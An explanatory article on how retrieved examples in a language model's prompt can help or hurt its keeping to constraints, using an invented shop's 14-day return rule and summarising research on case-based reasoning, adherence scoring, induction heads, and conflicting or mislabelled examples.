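# Retrieved examples and how well language models keep to constraints

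## What does it mean to generate from retrieved examples under a constraint?

A language model writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. Early models used only the last few words. Later neural networks, as the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) recounts, condition each word on a much longer stretch of text, so it makes sense to give the model useful material before it answers. The text the model receives, called the prompt, usually contains a request and some instructions, and many systems add material that a search program has just fetched from a store. When that material consists of earlier requests with their answers, the model generates from retrieved examples.

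Most practical uses also put a constraint on the answer, which is a requirement it must meet, such as a word limit, a file format, a company policy or a tax rule. Adherence is the degree to which an answer meets its constraints. A retrieved example can improve adherence by showing what an acceptable answer looked like, but it can also reduce it, because an answer that was acceptable in the past or for another customer may break a rule that applies now.

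The running example is an invented shop that accepts returns within 14 days of purchase. A customer writes on day 20 asking to return a kettle. The shop's assistant is a language model that can retrieve past exchanges from a store. The closest match dates from when the limit was 30 days, and in it the shop accepted a return that a customer requested on day 21. The current rule requires the assistant to refuse the kettle, even though the closest example shows the shop accepting a return.

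### What goes into the prompt

The shop's prompt begins with instructions to answer customers politely, accept returns up to 14 days after purchase, quote the order number and keep replies under 40 words. The retrieved material comes next, followed by the new message. One of the templates in *RAGBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, has the same structure. Its instructions are to use the documents, admit when they lack the answer, and make nothing up. The model receives the whole prompt as one continuous text, so only wording, position and formatting distinguish the instructions from the retrieved material.

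GPT-3 made it widely known that a model can pick up a task from the prompt alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on that model, compared three set-ups: an instruction with no demonstration (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed throughout, and picking up a task this way is called in-context learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a few-shot prompt as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. For instance, the prompt might list Chinese words with their English translations, and the model then translates a new word. Researchers have offered several explanations of why this works, and which one is right affects how closely we should expect a model to copy its examples.

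A retrieval system picks demonstrations for each request, whereas someone who writes a few-shot prompt by hand picks them once. This approach grew out of *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which connected a pre-trained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and then trained the generator further to use it. Part of the appeal was that people can inspect and correct an index directly, which is hard to do with knowledge stored in a model's weights. The term retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) now also covers a simpler method with no extra training, in which a system searches a data store, pastes the results into the prompt and has the model answer.

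The search itself usually runs on embeddings, lists of numbers that another model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Marom (2025), in *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, gives the standard recipe. The system embeds every stored text in advance, embeds the new query when it arrives, and computes the cosine similarity of the query with each stored text,

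$$\text{CosineSim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then takes the *k* texts with the highest values. A message about returning a kettle on day 20 and a message about returning a toaster on day 21 would score very high together. The return limit in force at the time of the toaster has no effect on the score unless somebody wrote it into the stored text or built a filter for it.

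### Examples, cases and passages

Such a search can return passages or examples, and much of the confusion in this area comes from calling both "context". A passage is text that informs the answer, such as the shop's returns page. An example is an input paired with the output somebody gave for it. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) makes roughly this distinction between RAG, which injects information related to the task, and in-context demonstrations, which adapt the model to the task's format. The distinction is less clean in practice. The toaster exchange shows the model how the shop words its replies, but it also contains the information that the shop once took something back on day 21.

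A case is a fuller record than an example. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, write it as a tuple (*P*, *S*, *O*, *M*) of the problem, the solution, the outcome, and metadata such as the time, the surrounding conditions and the record's origin. For the toaster, *P* is the request on day 21, *S* is the acceptance, *O* might be that the refund went through without complaint, and *M* would hold the date and the 30-day limit. A system that pastes only the request and the reply into the prompt reduces the case to an example by dropping *O* and *M*, and without *M* a reader can't tell that the precedent no longer applies.

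A model can learn from past cases without seeing them in its prompt. In *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) work with models that issue tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. Each case records the user's query, the model's reasoning, the call, its result, and a profile of how hard the task was and what went wrong, which the researchers contrast with isolated input-output pairs. Their system uses signals extracted from the cases to reward or penalise the model during training, so the knowledge is stored in the model's weights and the prompt contains no old answer to copy.

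### The four steps of case-based reasoning

Solving problems from stored cases is a much older idea than language models. Later work still cites Aamodt and Plaza's (1994) overview, *Case-Based Reasoning*, for its basic cycle. They trace the field to Roger Schank's theory of memory and to CYRUS, a program by Janet Kolodner at Yale that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of another patient from two weeks earlier. If the two are similar in their important symptoms, and not in their hair colour, the physician can reuse the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

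They divide the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. To retrieve a case, the system works out which features of the new problem matter, collects plausible matches and selects the best one. Some of the programs they describe compare only surface features, while others use knowledge of the domain to explain why two cases match.

Reuse can mean copying the old solution or adapting it. Copying suits simple classification, where the differences between the two cases do not matter. For cases where they do matter, Aamodt and Plaza distinguish two ways to adapt. Transformational reuse modifies the old solution, while derivational reuse reruns the method that produced it on the new facts. Copying the solution from the toaster case would allow the kettle to be returned, but rerunning its method (count the days since purchase, compare with the limit in force, decide) leads to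 a refusal, because 20 days is over the 14-day limit.

Revising has two parts, a test and a repair. The test usually happens outside the system, when someone applies the solution in the real world, a teacher checks it, or a simulation runs it. CHEF, a program that planned cooking recipes, ran each recipe through an internal model, produced a causal explanation of any failure and added steps to prevent it. Results can take several months for some medical treatments, and Aamodt and Plaza allow a system to store the case in the meantime if it is marked as unevaluated. The last step, retaining, involves choosing what to keep and how to index it, and failures are also worth keeping as warnings.

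General knowledge of the domain supports all four steps of the cycle, and Aamodt and Plaza note that this knowledge can take the form of a set of rules. A constraint enters the cycle through this knowledge, and past cases alone do not supply it.

A system that retrieves and prompts goes through only the first half. Marom maps RAG search onto retrieve and RAG generation onto reuse, then leaves the other two steps to each application, on the ground that it is hard in general to detect automatically that a model's solution is wrong and to mend it. *CBR-RAG* (2024), a system for legal question answering, likewise takes its cue from the retrieval step, using cases to build the context for the model. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) finds that most existing work still treats past cases mainly as examples for the prompt. For the shop, the difference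 looks like this:

| Step | Full cycle | Plain retrieve-and-prompt system |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds the toaster case, with its date and the 30-day limit | Finds the toaster exchange by similarity of wording |
| Reuse | Repeats the day count against the limit of 14 | Leaves it to the model whether to copy or adapt |
| Revise | Tests the draft reply against the policy and repairs it | Missing: the draft goes to the customer |
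| Retain | Stores the refusal with its date and the rule behind it | Missing, unless someone adds a log |

Omitting the revise step hurts adherence most, since it is the only step meant solely to catch a bad answer before anyone relies on it. A strong model may well notice the 14-day limit in the instructions and refuse the return anyway, but it has then done the adapting and the checking in one pass, with no separate test of the answer.

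Some recent systems do save their new results to memory for later retrieval. *Memento* (2025) describes an agent, a model that acts in several steps, whose behaviour factors into retrieving a case, generating an action from it, receiving a reward, and adding the new state, action and reward to memory. A single factor in that formula, the model's output given the case, covers both reuse and revision. Revision therefore happens before evaluation, whereas in Aamodt and Plaza's account it repairs a solution that has failed a test. The agent also stores every result. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, points to this lack of a filter and adds a five-gate quality check before storage.

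Hatalis and colleagues propose a formula for the same decision, which keeps a new case if a weighted sum of its novelty, effectiveness and generalisability passes a threshold. The toaster case could have scored well on all three when the shop accepted the return. The formula has no term for whether the rule behind a case is still in force, so a carefully filtered store can still contain outdated cases.

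### What kinds of constraint are there?

A program can check some constraints by itself. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a test (IFEval) entirely from these, with 25 types of instruction across 541 prompts, such as writing more than 400 words, answering in JSON (a common data format), or using no commas. Even these checks can give the wrong result. If the instruction is to end an email with the words "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a reader would accept the email, but a program that looks for the exact string would reject it because of the formatting marks.

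Code and tool calls also belong here, at least in part. Pang and colleagues sort failed calls by whether the function name is wrong, a parameter is missing, a value has the wrong type, a value violates a stated restriction, or a value is otherwise incorrect. A program can catch most of these errors from the tool's specification, but it needs a reference answer to catch the last kind.

Other constraints require judgement, such as whether a refusal is courteous or whether a reply respects a policy against giving medical advice. *Instructions are all you need* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, calls these constraints soft and the countable ones hard. It scores hard constraints by program, as 1 or 0, and trains a separate model to estimate the probability that an answer meets a soft one. It makes the training data by generating one answer with the constraint in the instruction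 and one without it, then labelling the first as compliant and the second as not. This must sometimes mislabel answers, since a model can ignore a constraint or satisfy it by luck, but the paper reports that the labels agree closely with human annotation.

More commonly, a language model is asked to act as judge. A template in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the judge one constraint and one output, then asks for a short deduction and a score. The score is 0 or 1 if the constraint is all-or-nothing, and can fall anywhere in between if the constraint can be partly met. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, objects that such judges struggle with many simultaneous constraints in the same cases as the models under test. Judging one constraint at a time probably weakens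 that objection, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads the policy.

Other constraints govern how the model must reach an answer. Tax and baggage rules are typical examples. Suppose an airline charges 40 euros for a second bag and 60 euros for any bag over 23 kilograms. A passenger with two bags, one of them weighing 25 kilograms, owes 100 euros if the tariff adds the charges together and 60 if it applies only the higher one. A format check can confirm that the reply contains an amount in euros, but checking the amount itself requires a known answer or a program that implements the tariff. Even a correct total does not prove that the model applied the tariff correctly, because two mistakes can cancel out. The shop's 14-day limit is a simple rule of this kind, since the model has to find two dates, calculate the days between them and compare the result with the limit.

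### How is adherence scored?

Suppose the assistant copies the toaster reply with few changes: "Thank you for your message. We are happy to accept your return under order 4471 and will refund you within five days." This reply meets three of the shop's four constraints, since it is under 40 words, quotes the order number, and is polite, but it breaks the 14-day limit. Loose adherence, the share of constraints met, is therefore 75%. Strict adherence requires meeting all four, so the reply scores 0.

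Now add a second reply, to a different customer, that meets all four. Over the pair, strict adherence is 50% and loose adherence 87.5%. Vasileva writes the general formulas as follows, for *m* prompts with *k* constraints each, where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer to prompt *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{loose} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

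The strict score is a product, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The loose score weights every constraint equally, which is a weakness in a setting like the shop's, where a reply that runs to 41 words and a reply that gives away a refund both get 75%.

The same pair of measures goes by several names. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) calls them hard and soft success rates, while Zhou and colleagues call them prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. The soft success rate and instruction-level accuracy differ slightly when prompts have different numbers of constraints. For example, one prompt might have a single constraint, which the answer meets, and another might have four, of which the answer meets two. Zhou and colleagues pool all the instructions, which gives three out of five, or 60%. *MDP-GRPO* calculates the share met for each prompt and averages those shares, which gives 75%.

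More confusingly, Zhou and colleagues use "strict" and "loose" for a different distinction. Their strict check takes the answer exactly as it stands. Their loose check also passes an answer if it would comply after removing bold and italic marks, the opening line, the closing line, or some combination of these. The loose check therefore passes the answer with the cake postscript, but it also passes some answers that do break a word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one, a difference of 2.4 points. Counting instructions individually made a larger difference, since GPT-4 followed 83.6% of them under the strict check.

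That gap widens quickly as the number of constraints grows. Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, all of which a program could check. One sample prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" in it. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, met 79.8% of constraints but satisfied every constraint in only 64.2% of prompts, and that share fell below half at seven constraints. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, met 46.4% of constraints and fully satisfied 12.4% of prompts. The test did not include the newest flagship models, which may well handle more constraints.

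Vasileva attributes the collapse to failures being nearly independent, so that the chances of meeting each constraint multiply. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would then meet eight together about 66% of the time. The averages over the whole panel do not fit this calculation. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average, which would predict meeting all eight in under 0.1% of prompts, but they did so in 5.7%. Presumably the strong models supply most of those full passes, which is hidden when they are averaged with weak ones. Strict adherence still depends on meeting each constraint more reliably. Asking the models to plan first did not help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints. The prompts in this experiment contained instructions but no worked examples, so the results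 leave open whether a retrieved example, which can show several constraints met together in one text, would do better.

### Faithful to the text, or faithful to the rule?

Developers of RAG systems often worry first about faithfulness, which means that an answer stays with the retrieved text and adds nothing of its own. The *RAGBench* template guards faithfulness by banning the model from making things up. But faithfulness does not guarantee adherence when the retrieved text conflicts with the rule. The reply that accepts the kettle is faithful to the toaster case, even in its wording, but it breaks the rule. A check that compared the reply only with the retrieved case would miss the violation.

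The reverse can happen too. The assistant might refuse the return and explain that the shop has a ten-day limit. The refusal is correct, since day 20 is past both this limit and the real one, but the ten-day limit appears nowhere in the prompt. A program that checks only whether the assistant refused would pass this reply, and the same mistake would then give a customer who writes on day 12 the wrong answer.

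If the search also retrieves the current returns page, "faithful" no longer has a single meaning, because the page and the case contradict each other. An instruction to use the retrieved documents doesn't help the model choose between them. Somebody has to specify, either in the prompt or in a check that runs after the model answers, that the page is the rule and the case is only a record of what the shop once did.

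## Why do language models imitate the examples they are shown?

Language models imitate the examples in their prompts, even when nobody tells them to, because they are trained to predict the next token. Text often repeats its own patterns, as in forms, lists and letters, so a model that continues an earlier pattern predicts better. Some researchers have identified the parts of the network that find a matching pattern earlier in the text and copy it. Others treat the examples as evidence about which task the prompt contains, which lets them estimate how many contrary examples would outweigh a written rule.

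### Copying what followed an earlier match

Most language models are transformers, which are networks made up of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of heads that together continue a repeated pattern, and calls the second head of each pair an induction head.

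Suppose the toaster exchange in the prompt includes the line "Reply: We are happy to accept your return", and the whole prompt ends with the kettle message and the word "Reply:". Counting each word as one token, the two heads work like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "We" now carries a trace of "Reply:".
2. At the end of the prompt, the induction head compares the current token, "Reply:", with those traces. It finds the match at "We".
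3. The induction head copies "We" forward, which makes "We" a more likely next token.
4. Once the model has written "We", the same steps lead to "are", then to "happy", and so on through the sentence.

The second head uses the first head's output, so a model with a single layer cannot form this circuit. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot predict from what it memorised in training. They counted a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and also raises that token's probability.

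Exact copying would give the kettle customer the wrong order number. Olsson and colleagues suggest that circuits in larger models perform a fuzzy version of this copying, in which the earlier text only has to resemble the current text. "Toaster" could then match "kettle", and the model could fill in the new order number. Neither version involves checking whether the earlier answer would still be right.

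The evidence for this mechanism gets weaker as models grow. The researchers analysed 34 transformers and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, induction heads formed just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. The researchers measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which covers much more than following worked examples.

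*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the causal test to somewhat larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) predicted artificial sequences no better than chance when every induction head was switched off. A model with 3 billion parameters did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

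Copying is probably only part of the mechanism, though. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models it studied, the two mechanisms were distinct but correlated.

### Inferring which task is meant

If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, even though the prompt has no instruction to give a nationality and "a physicist" would also complete the sentence. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that training documents are coherent. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation.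 To predict the later sentences of a document, a model has to work out from the earlier ones what kind of document it is, and it can apply the same skill to a list of examples.

Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, which for a finite set of them is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\; p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

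The last factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. Each example multiplies the odds of one concept over another by a likelihood ratio, the example's probability under the first concept divided by its probability under the second. As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability moves to the concept that makes them most probable, and the model's answers follow that concept.

The researchers prove that this works in a simplified setting where simple random processes generate the documents, the model has learned their distribution perfectly, and the concept behind the prompt occurred in training. Even in this setting, a prompt is unlike the training documents, because biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each example to add more information about the concept than these unusual transitions take away. Longer examples help meet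 this condition because their inputs, as well as their answers, carry information about the concept. A long customer exchange should therefore influence the model more than a short one.

The researchers trained small models on artificial text, and these behaved much as the theory predicts, becoming more accurate as the examples grew in number and length. Like large models, they were also sensitive to the order of the examples and, in some settings, did better with no examples than with a few.

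A weakness of the theory is that it assumes the model selects a concept it already knows. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) tested this by altering the responses in familiar tasks, and found that models could learn the altered tasks from examples. Models did substantially worse when the prompts were altered instead, which is evidence against the idea that training gives them a general-purpose learning algorithm. The paper proposes that models combine simple tasks they already know. This would fit the shop example, because the shop's exact returns policy probably never appeared in training, but counting days and comparing two numbers certainly did.

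### How many contrary examples outweigh a rule?

The inference account allows a rough calculation for the kettle. All the numbers in it are invented, as an illustration. The stated rule is the 14-day limit, and the rival is the old limit of 30 days. Suppose the instruction makes the stated rule 20 times likelier than the rival. Each retrieved example in which the shop accepts a return after about three weeks favours the rival by 3 to 1. It doesn't rule out the 14-day limit, because the shop might have made an exception for a good customer. After *n* such examples the odds are

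$$\frac{P(\text{14 days})}{P(\text{30 days})} = \frac{20}{3^{\,n}}.$$

After two examples, the odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the stated rule, and a third shifts them to 27 to 20 against it. If the assistant always follows the more likely rule, it refuses after two examples and accepts after three. If it picks between the rules in proportion to their probabilities, it would already accept about three kettles in ten after two examples.

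The 3-to-1 ratio depends on what information the store has kept. If each example also showed its date and the 30-day limit then in force, an acceptance after three weeks would be expected under either hypothesis about today's rule. The ratio would then be close to 1 to 1, and ideally the examples would leave the odds at 20 to 1. Without the date and limit, the same harmless records become evidence against the current rule.

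Real models depart from this calculation in several ways. One is that later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one, which the models would not normally adopt. The probability of answering in character rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. A simple formula fitted this well:

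$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here *b* is the starting point, *N* the number of examples, $\gamma$ the strength of the first example, and $\alpha$ the discount on later ones. With $\alpha = 0$, every example counts in full, as in the shop calculation. The table adds a version with $\alpha = 0.5$, also an invented value.

| Contrary examples | Probability of the 14-day rule, full evidence | Probability of the 14-day rule, discounted evidence |
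|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 69% | 81% |
| 3 | 43% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 47% |

With discounting, the switch comes at the eighth example instead of the third. Across five personas, the predictions of Bigelow and colleagues correlated at 0.98 with held-out data from Llama 3.1 8B. However, they fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it is little help in predicting any single reply. The three models they tested also had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

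Models can also adjust their predictions too little or too much in response to evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next. If every possible bias is treated as equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (1 + heads)/(2 + flips), which is 75% after eight heads in ten flips. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Such overconfidence would make the shop's problem appear sooner, because if each contrary example counted 5 to 1 against the rule, two would be enough to overturn it.

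Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) also used coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, but they found that the updates were broadly sound and attributed most of the deviation to poor starting odds. In their tests, the flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, so starting odds of 20 to 1 in favor of an instruction may be too high.

The calculation leaves out the order of the examples, although order affects real models. It also assumes that the examples are independent, but a similarity search often returns near-duplicates, and three records of the same goodwill gesture should count for little more than one.

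### What do models take from an example?

So far the calculation has assumed that the model picks up the decision in an example, but experimental results differ on how far it does. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. They used six language models, each with two methods of obtaining a prediction, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

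Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out. If that held everywhere, the assistant would learn from the toaster case how to word a reply, but the case would have little influence on its decision. The conclusion did not quite hold even in their own data, where GPT-J's classification score dropped by nearly 10% when every label was wrong.

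Random labels are also a weak test. With two possible labels, about half the random ones are correct, so the examples don't consistently support a different labeling. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used a stronger test. They reversed the labels, so that every positive film review in the prompt was labeled negative and vice versa, and a model that followed the examples perfectly would get every test question wrong.

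The larger models partly followed the reversed labels. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them reversed, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Small models barely changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing, which helps explain why the 2022 experiments found so little effect.

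Later tests support the finding that labels matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples and again found that reversed labels influenced larger models more. This held with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. These models are now old, but the trend gives no reason to expect that scale alone will stop a model from following a bad example.

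In experiments by Wei and colleagues, instruction tuning made models hold on to the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" when the examples reversed those labels. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, while its instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing. But when the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that only the examples showed which label meant what, tuning made the models better at learning the mapping. A return limit is more like "foo" and "bar" than like a film review, because nothing a model learned in training makes 14 days more correct than 30. The model has to get the limit from the prompt, and the old case is one of the places it can find it.

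*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how much examples help a model keep to the allowed answers (the label space), use the right format and choose the correct answer (discrimination). Suppose a model sorts 100 reviews into positive and negative, and without examples it calls ten of them "neutral", which the task does not allow. With examples it labels seven of those ten correctly, but it now calls one review "neutral" that it had labelled correctly before. The label-space gain is then 7 − 1 = 6 points. The format gain is calculated in the same way, using answers that have the right meaning but are worded in a way the scoring program cannot recognise. Discrimination covers only answers that were allowed and recognisable both with and without examples. It is the number that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from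 right to wrong.

In tests of GPT-3.5-era models and two open models on nine classification datasets, five randomly chosen examples always made the models better at using the allowed labels and the expected format. The examples did not reliably help them choose the correct label. They corrected many answers but made a comparable number wrong, and on every dataset at least one model got worse at choosing. Listing the allowed labels in the instruction helped about as much as the examples for three of the four models, and adding examples to that list brought almost no further gain.

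Wrong labels sharply reduced discrimination but hardly affected label space and format. Discrimination contributed little to the total gain, so the overall score changed less. This would also explain the small losses in 2022.

Discrimination improved by a large margin when Long and colleagues retrieved the most similar examples instead of random ones, apparently because similar inputs tend to have the same correct label and the models followed the labels they saw. To check this, the researchers retrieved similar examples only from the wrong classes, and the models did worse than with random examples from those classes. The toaster case is also a similar example with the wrong answer. Good retrieval makes it more dangerous, because a less similar case would have had less influence.

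The models also imitated the style of the examples. When the researchers rewrote the example outputs in more formal English, ChatGPT's score for summarising dialogues fell from 28.8 to 26.7. The score counts word sequences shared with a casually worded reference summary, so the drop is indirect evidence that the model's summaries became more formal. This kind of imitation would help the shop if its old replies were polite and short.

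### One wrong example among several right ones

A search usually returns more than one example, so the shop might hope that four recent refusals would outweigh one old acceptance. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested a similar situation. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which. A prompt might show 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then ask for 6 ? 3. The third example uses subtraction and the others use addition, so the answer is 9 if the model follows the majority and 3 if it follows the corrupted example. In the other task, the model has to say which colour an invented word stands for, such as "zandolex", which means purple in three examples and blue in one.

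The researchers chose these tasks because the models could not do them from memory. Without examples, the four models scored 32% to 42% on the arithmetic task, roughly what guessing among three operators would give, and 3% to 8% on the invented words. With four correct examples, they scored at least 82% on both tasks.

Corrupting a single example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 on the arithmetic task. One corrupted example still lowered accuracy when the other seven were correct. If each example favours its rule by 3 to 1, as in the shop calculation, three examples against one should favour the majority rule by 9 to 1, so these models were not simply giving every example equal weight. The same corruption also lowered accuracy more in some positions than in others, although every example carried the same information.

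When corrupting an example turned a correct answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the new answer used the corrupted operator in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Both shares are well above the 50% expected if the models had chosen at random between the two wrong operators, which suggests that the corrupted example misled the models rather than merely confusing them.

Jiao and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether a given operator appeared among the examples. With one corrupted example, the probes could detect both the correct and the corrupted rule from the early-to-middle layers onwards. This shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it. They also used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped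 there. Neither rule had a noticeable probability until the late layers. At the latest layer they show, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 when all the examples were clean. With one corrupted example, the correct rule had a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted rule 0.22. The correct rule was still more probable on average, but its lead was small enough for the model to get individual questions wrong.

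They traced the problem to two groups of attention heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early-to-middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions and change their output sharply when the example there is corrupted. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, lose the most support for the correct rule when a corrupted example appears. Masking five to ten of these heads improved accuracy on corrupted prompts, while masking random heads lowered it. The table gives results for the arithmetic task.

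| Model | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with four correct examples | Largest relative gain from masking heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35% | 84% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 83% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 99% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 90% | 4.6% |

The paper's headline figure of over 10% therefore comes from the best settings of two models. It is also a relative gain, so a model at 60% accuracy would rise to about 67%. Masking supports the claim that these heads cause part of the problem, but most of the damage in the worst cases must have other causes. The late-layer heads may be fairly general, since 10 of the top 20 in Qwen3-4B were the same in both tasks.

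These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and a much larger one might weigh the majority of the examples correctly. The prompts also instructed the models to infer the operator from the examples without stating the correct one, so the models could only compare the examples with one another. The shop's prompt does state the 14-day limit, so its assistant can check the odd example against that limit.

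## Is the most similar example the right one to retrieve?

In the experiments on conflicting examples, researchers chose what went into the prompt, whereas a working system uses a search that usually returns the stored examples most similar to the new request. This tends to work better than picking at random. But this kind of search measures how similar two texts are, and a rule may depend on a detail that barely changes that similarity, such as whether a number is above or below 14.

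### Nearest neighbours against random examples

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, made an early case for retrieving similar examples. They first showed that GPT-3's accuracy at sorting film reviews into positive and negative depended on the examples, ranging from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets. They then tested it on the same 100 factual questions under two conditions. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly when the prompt contained the ten most similar questions from the training data, and 31% when it contained the ten least similar.

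Their method, nearest-neighbour selection, uses the usual embedding search to find the *k* closest stored inputs and puts them into the prompt with their answers. They measured closeness by cosine similarity or by straight-line distance. For vectors of length 1 the two give the same ranking, because

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\text{CosineSim}(a,b),$$

so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance.

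On a full test set of factual questions, the best version answered 41.6% correctly, compared with 28.6% for random examples. Some of this gain came from facts in the stored answers. For instance, one test question asked which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan were modelled on. The search found a nearly identical stored question whose answer contained "Persian", so the example supplied the fact just as a retrieved passage would.

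The film reviews show more clearly what similarity misses. Liu and colleagues tried labelling each review without GPT-3, by a majority vote among the labels of the nearest reviews. The vote was right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing, so a review's closest neighbours were about as likely to have the opposite label as the same one. Yet GPT-3 reached 92.0% with neighbours from the same embeddings in its prompt, against 88.0% with random examples. It could already recognise a positive review and evidently did not just copy the neighbours' labels. With an embedding model tuned on sentiment, the vote alone was right 92.5% of the time.

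General-purpose embeddings therefore missed the one feature that decided the answer, while embeddings tuned to that feature captured it. This doesn't happen in every task, since similar inputs tended to share a label in the classification datasets that Long and colleagues used. But the shop's assistant is in a weaker position than GPT-3 was with the reviews, because it didn't learn the return limit in training.

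### Matching words instead of meanings

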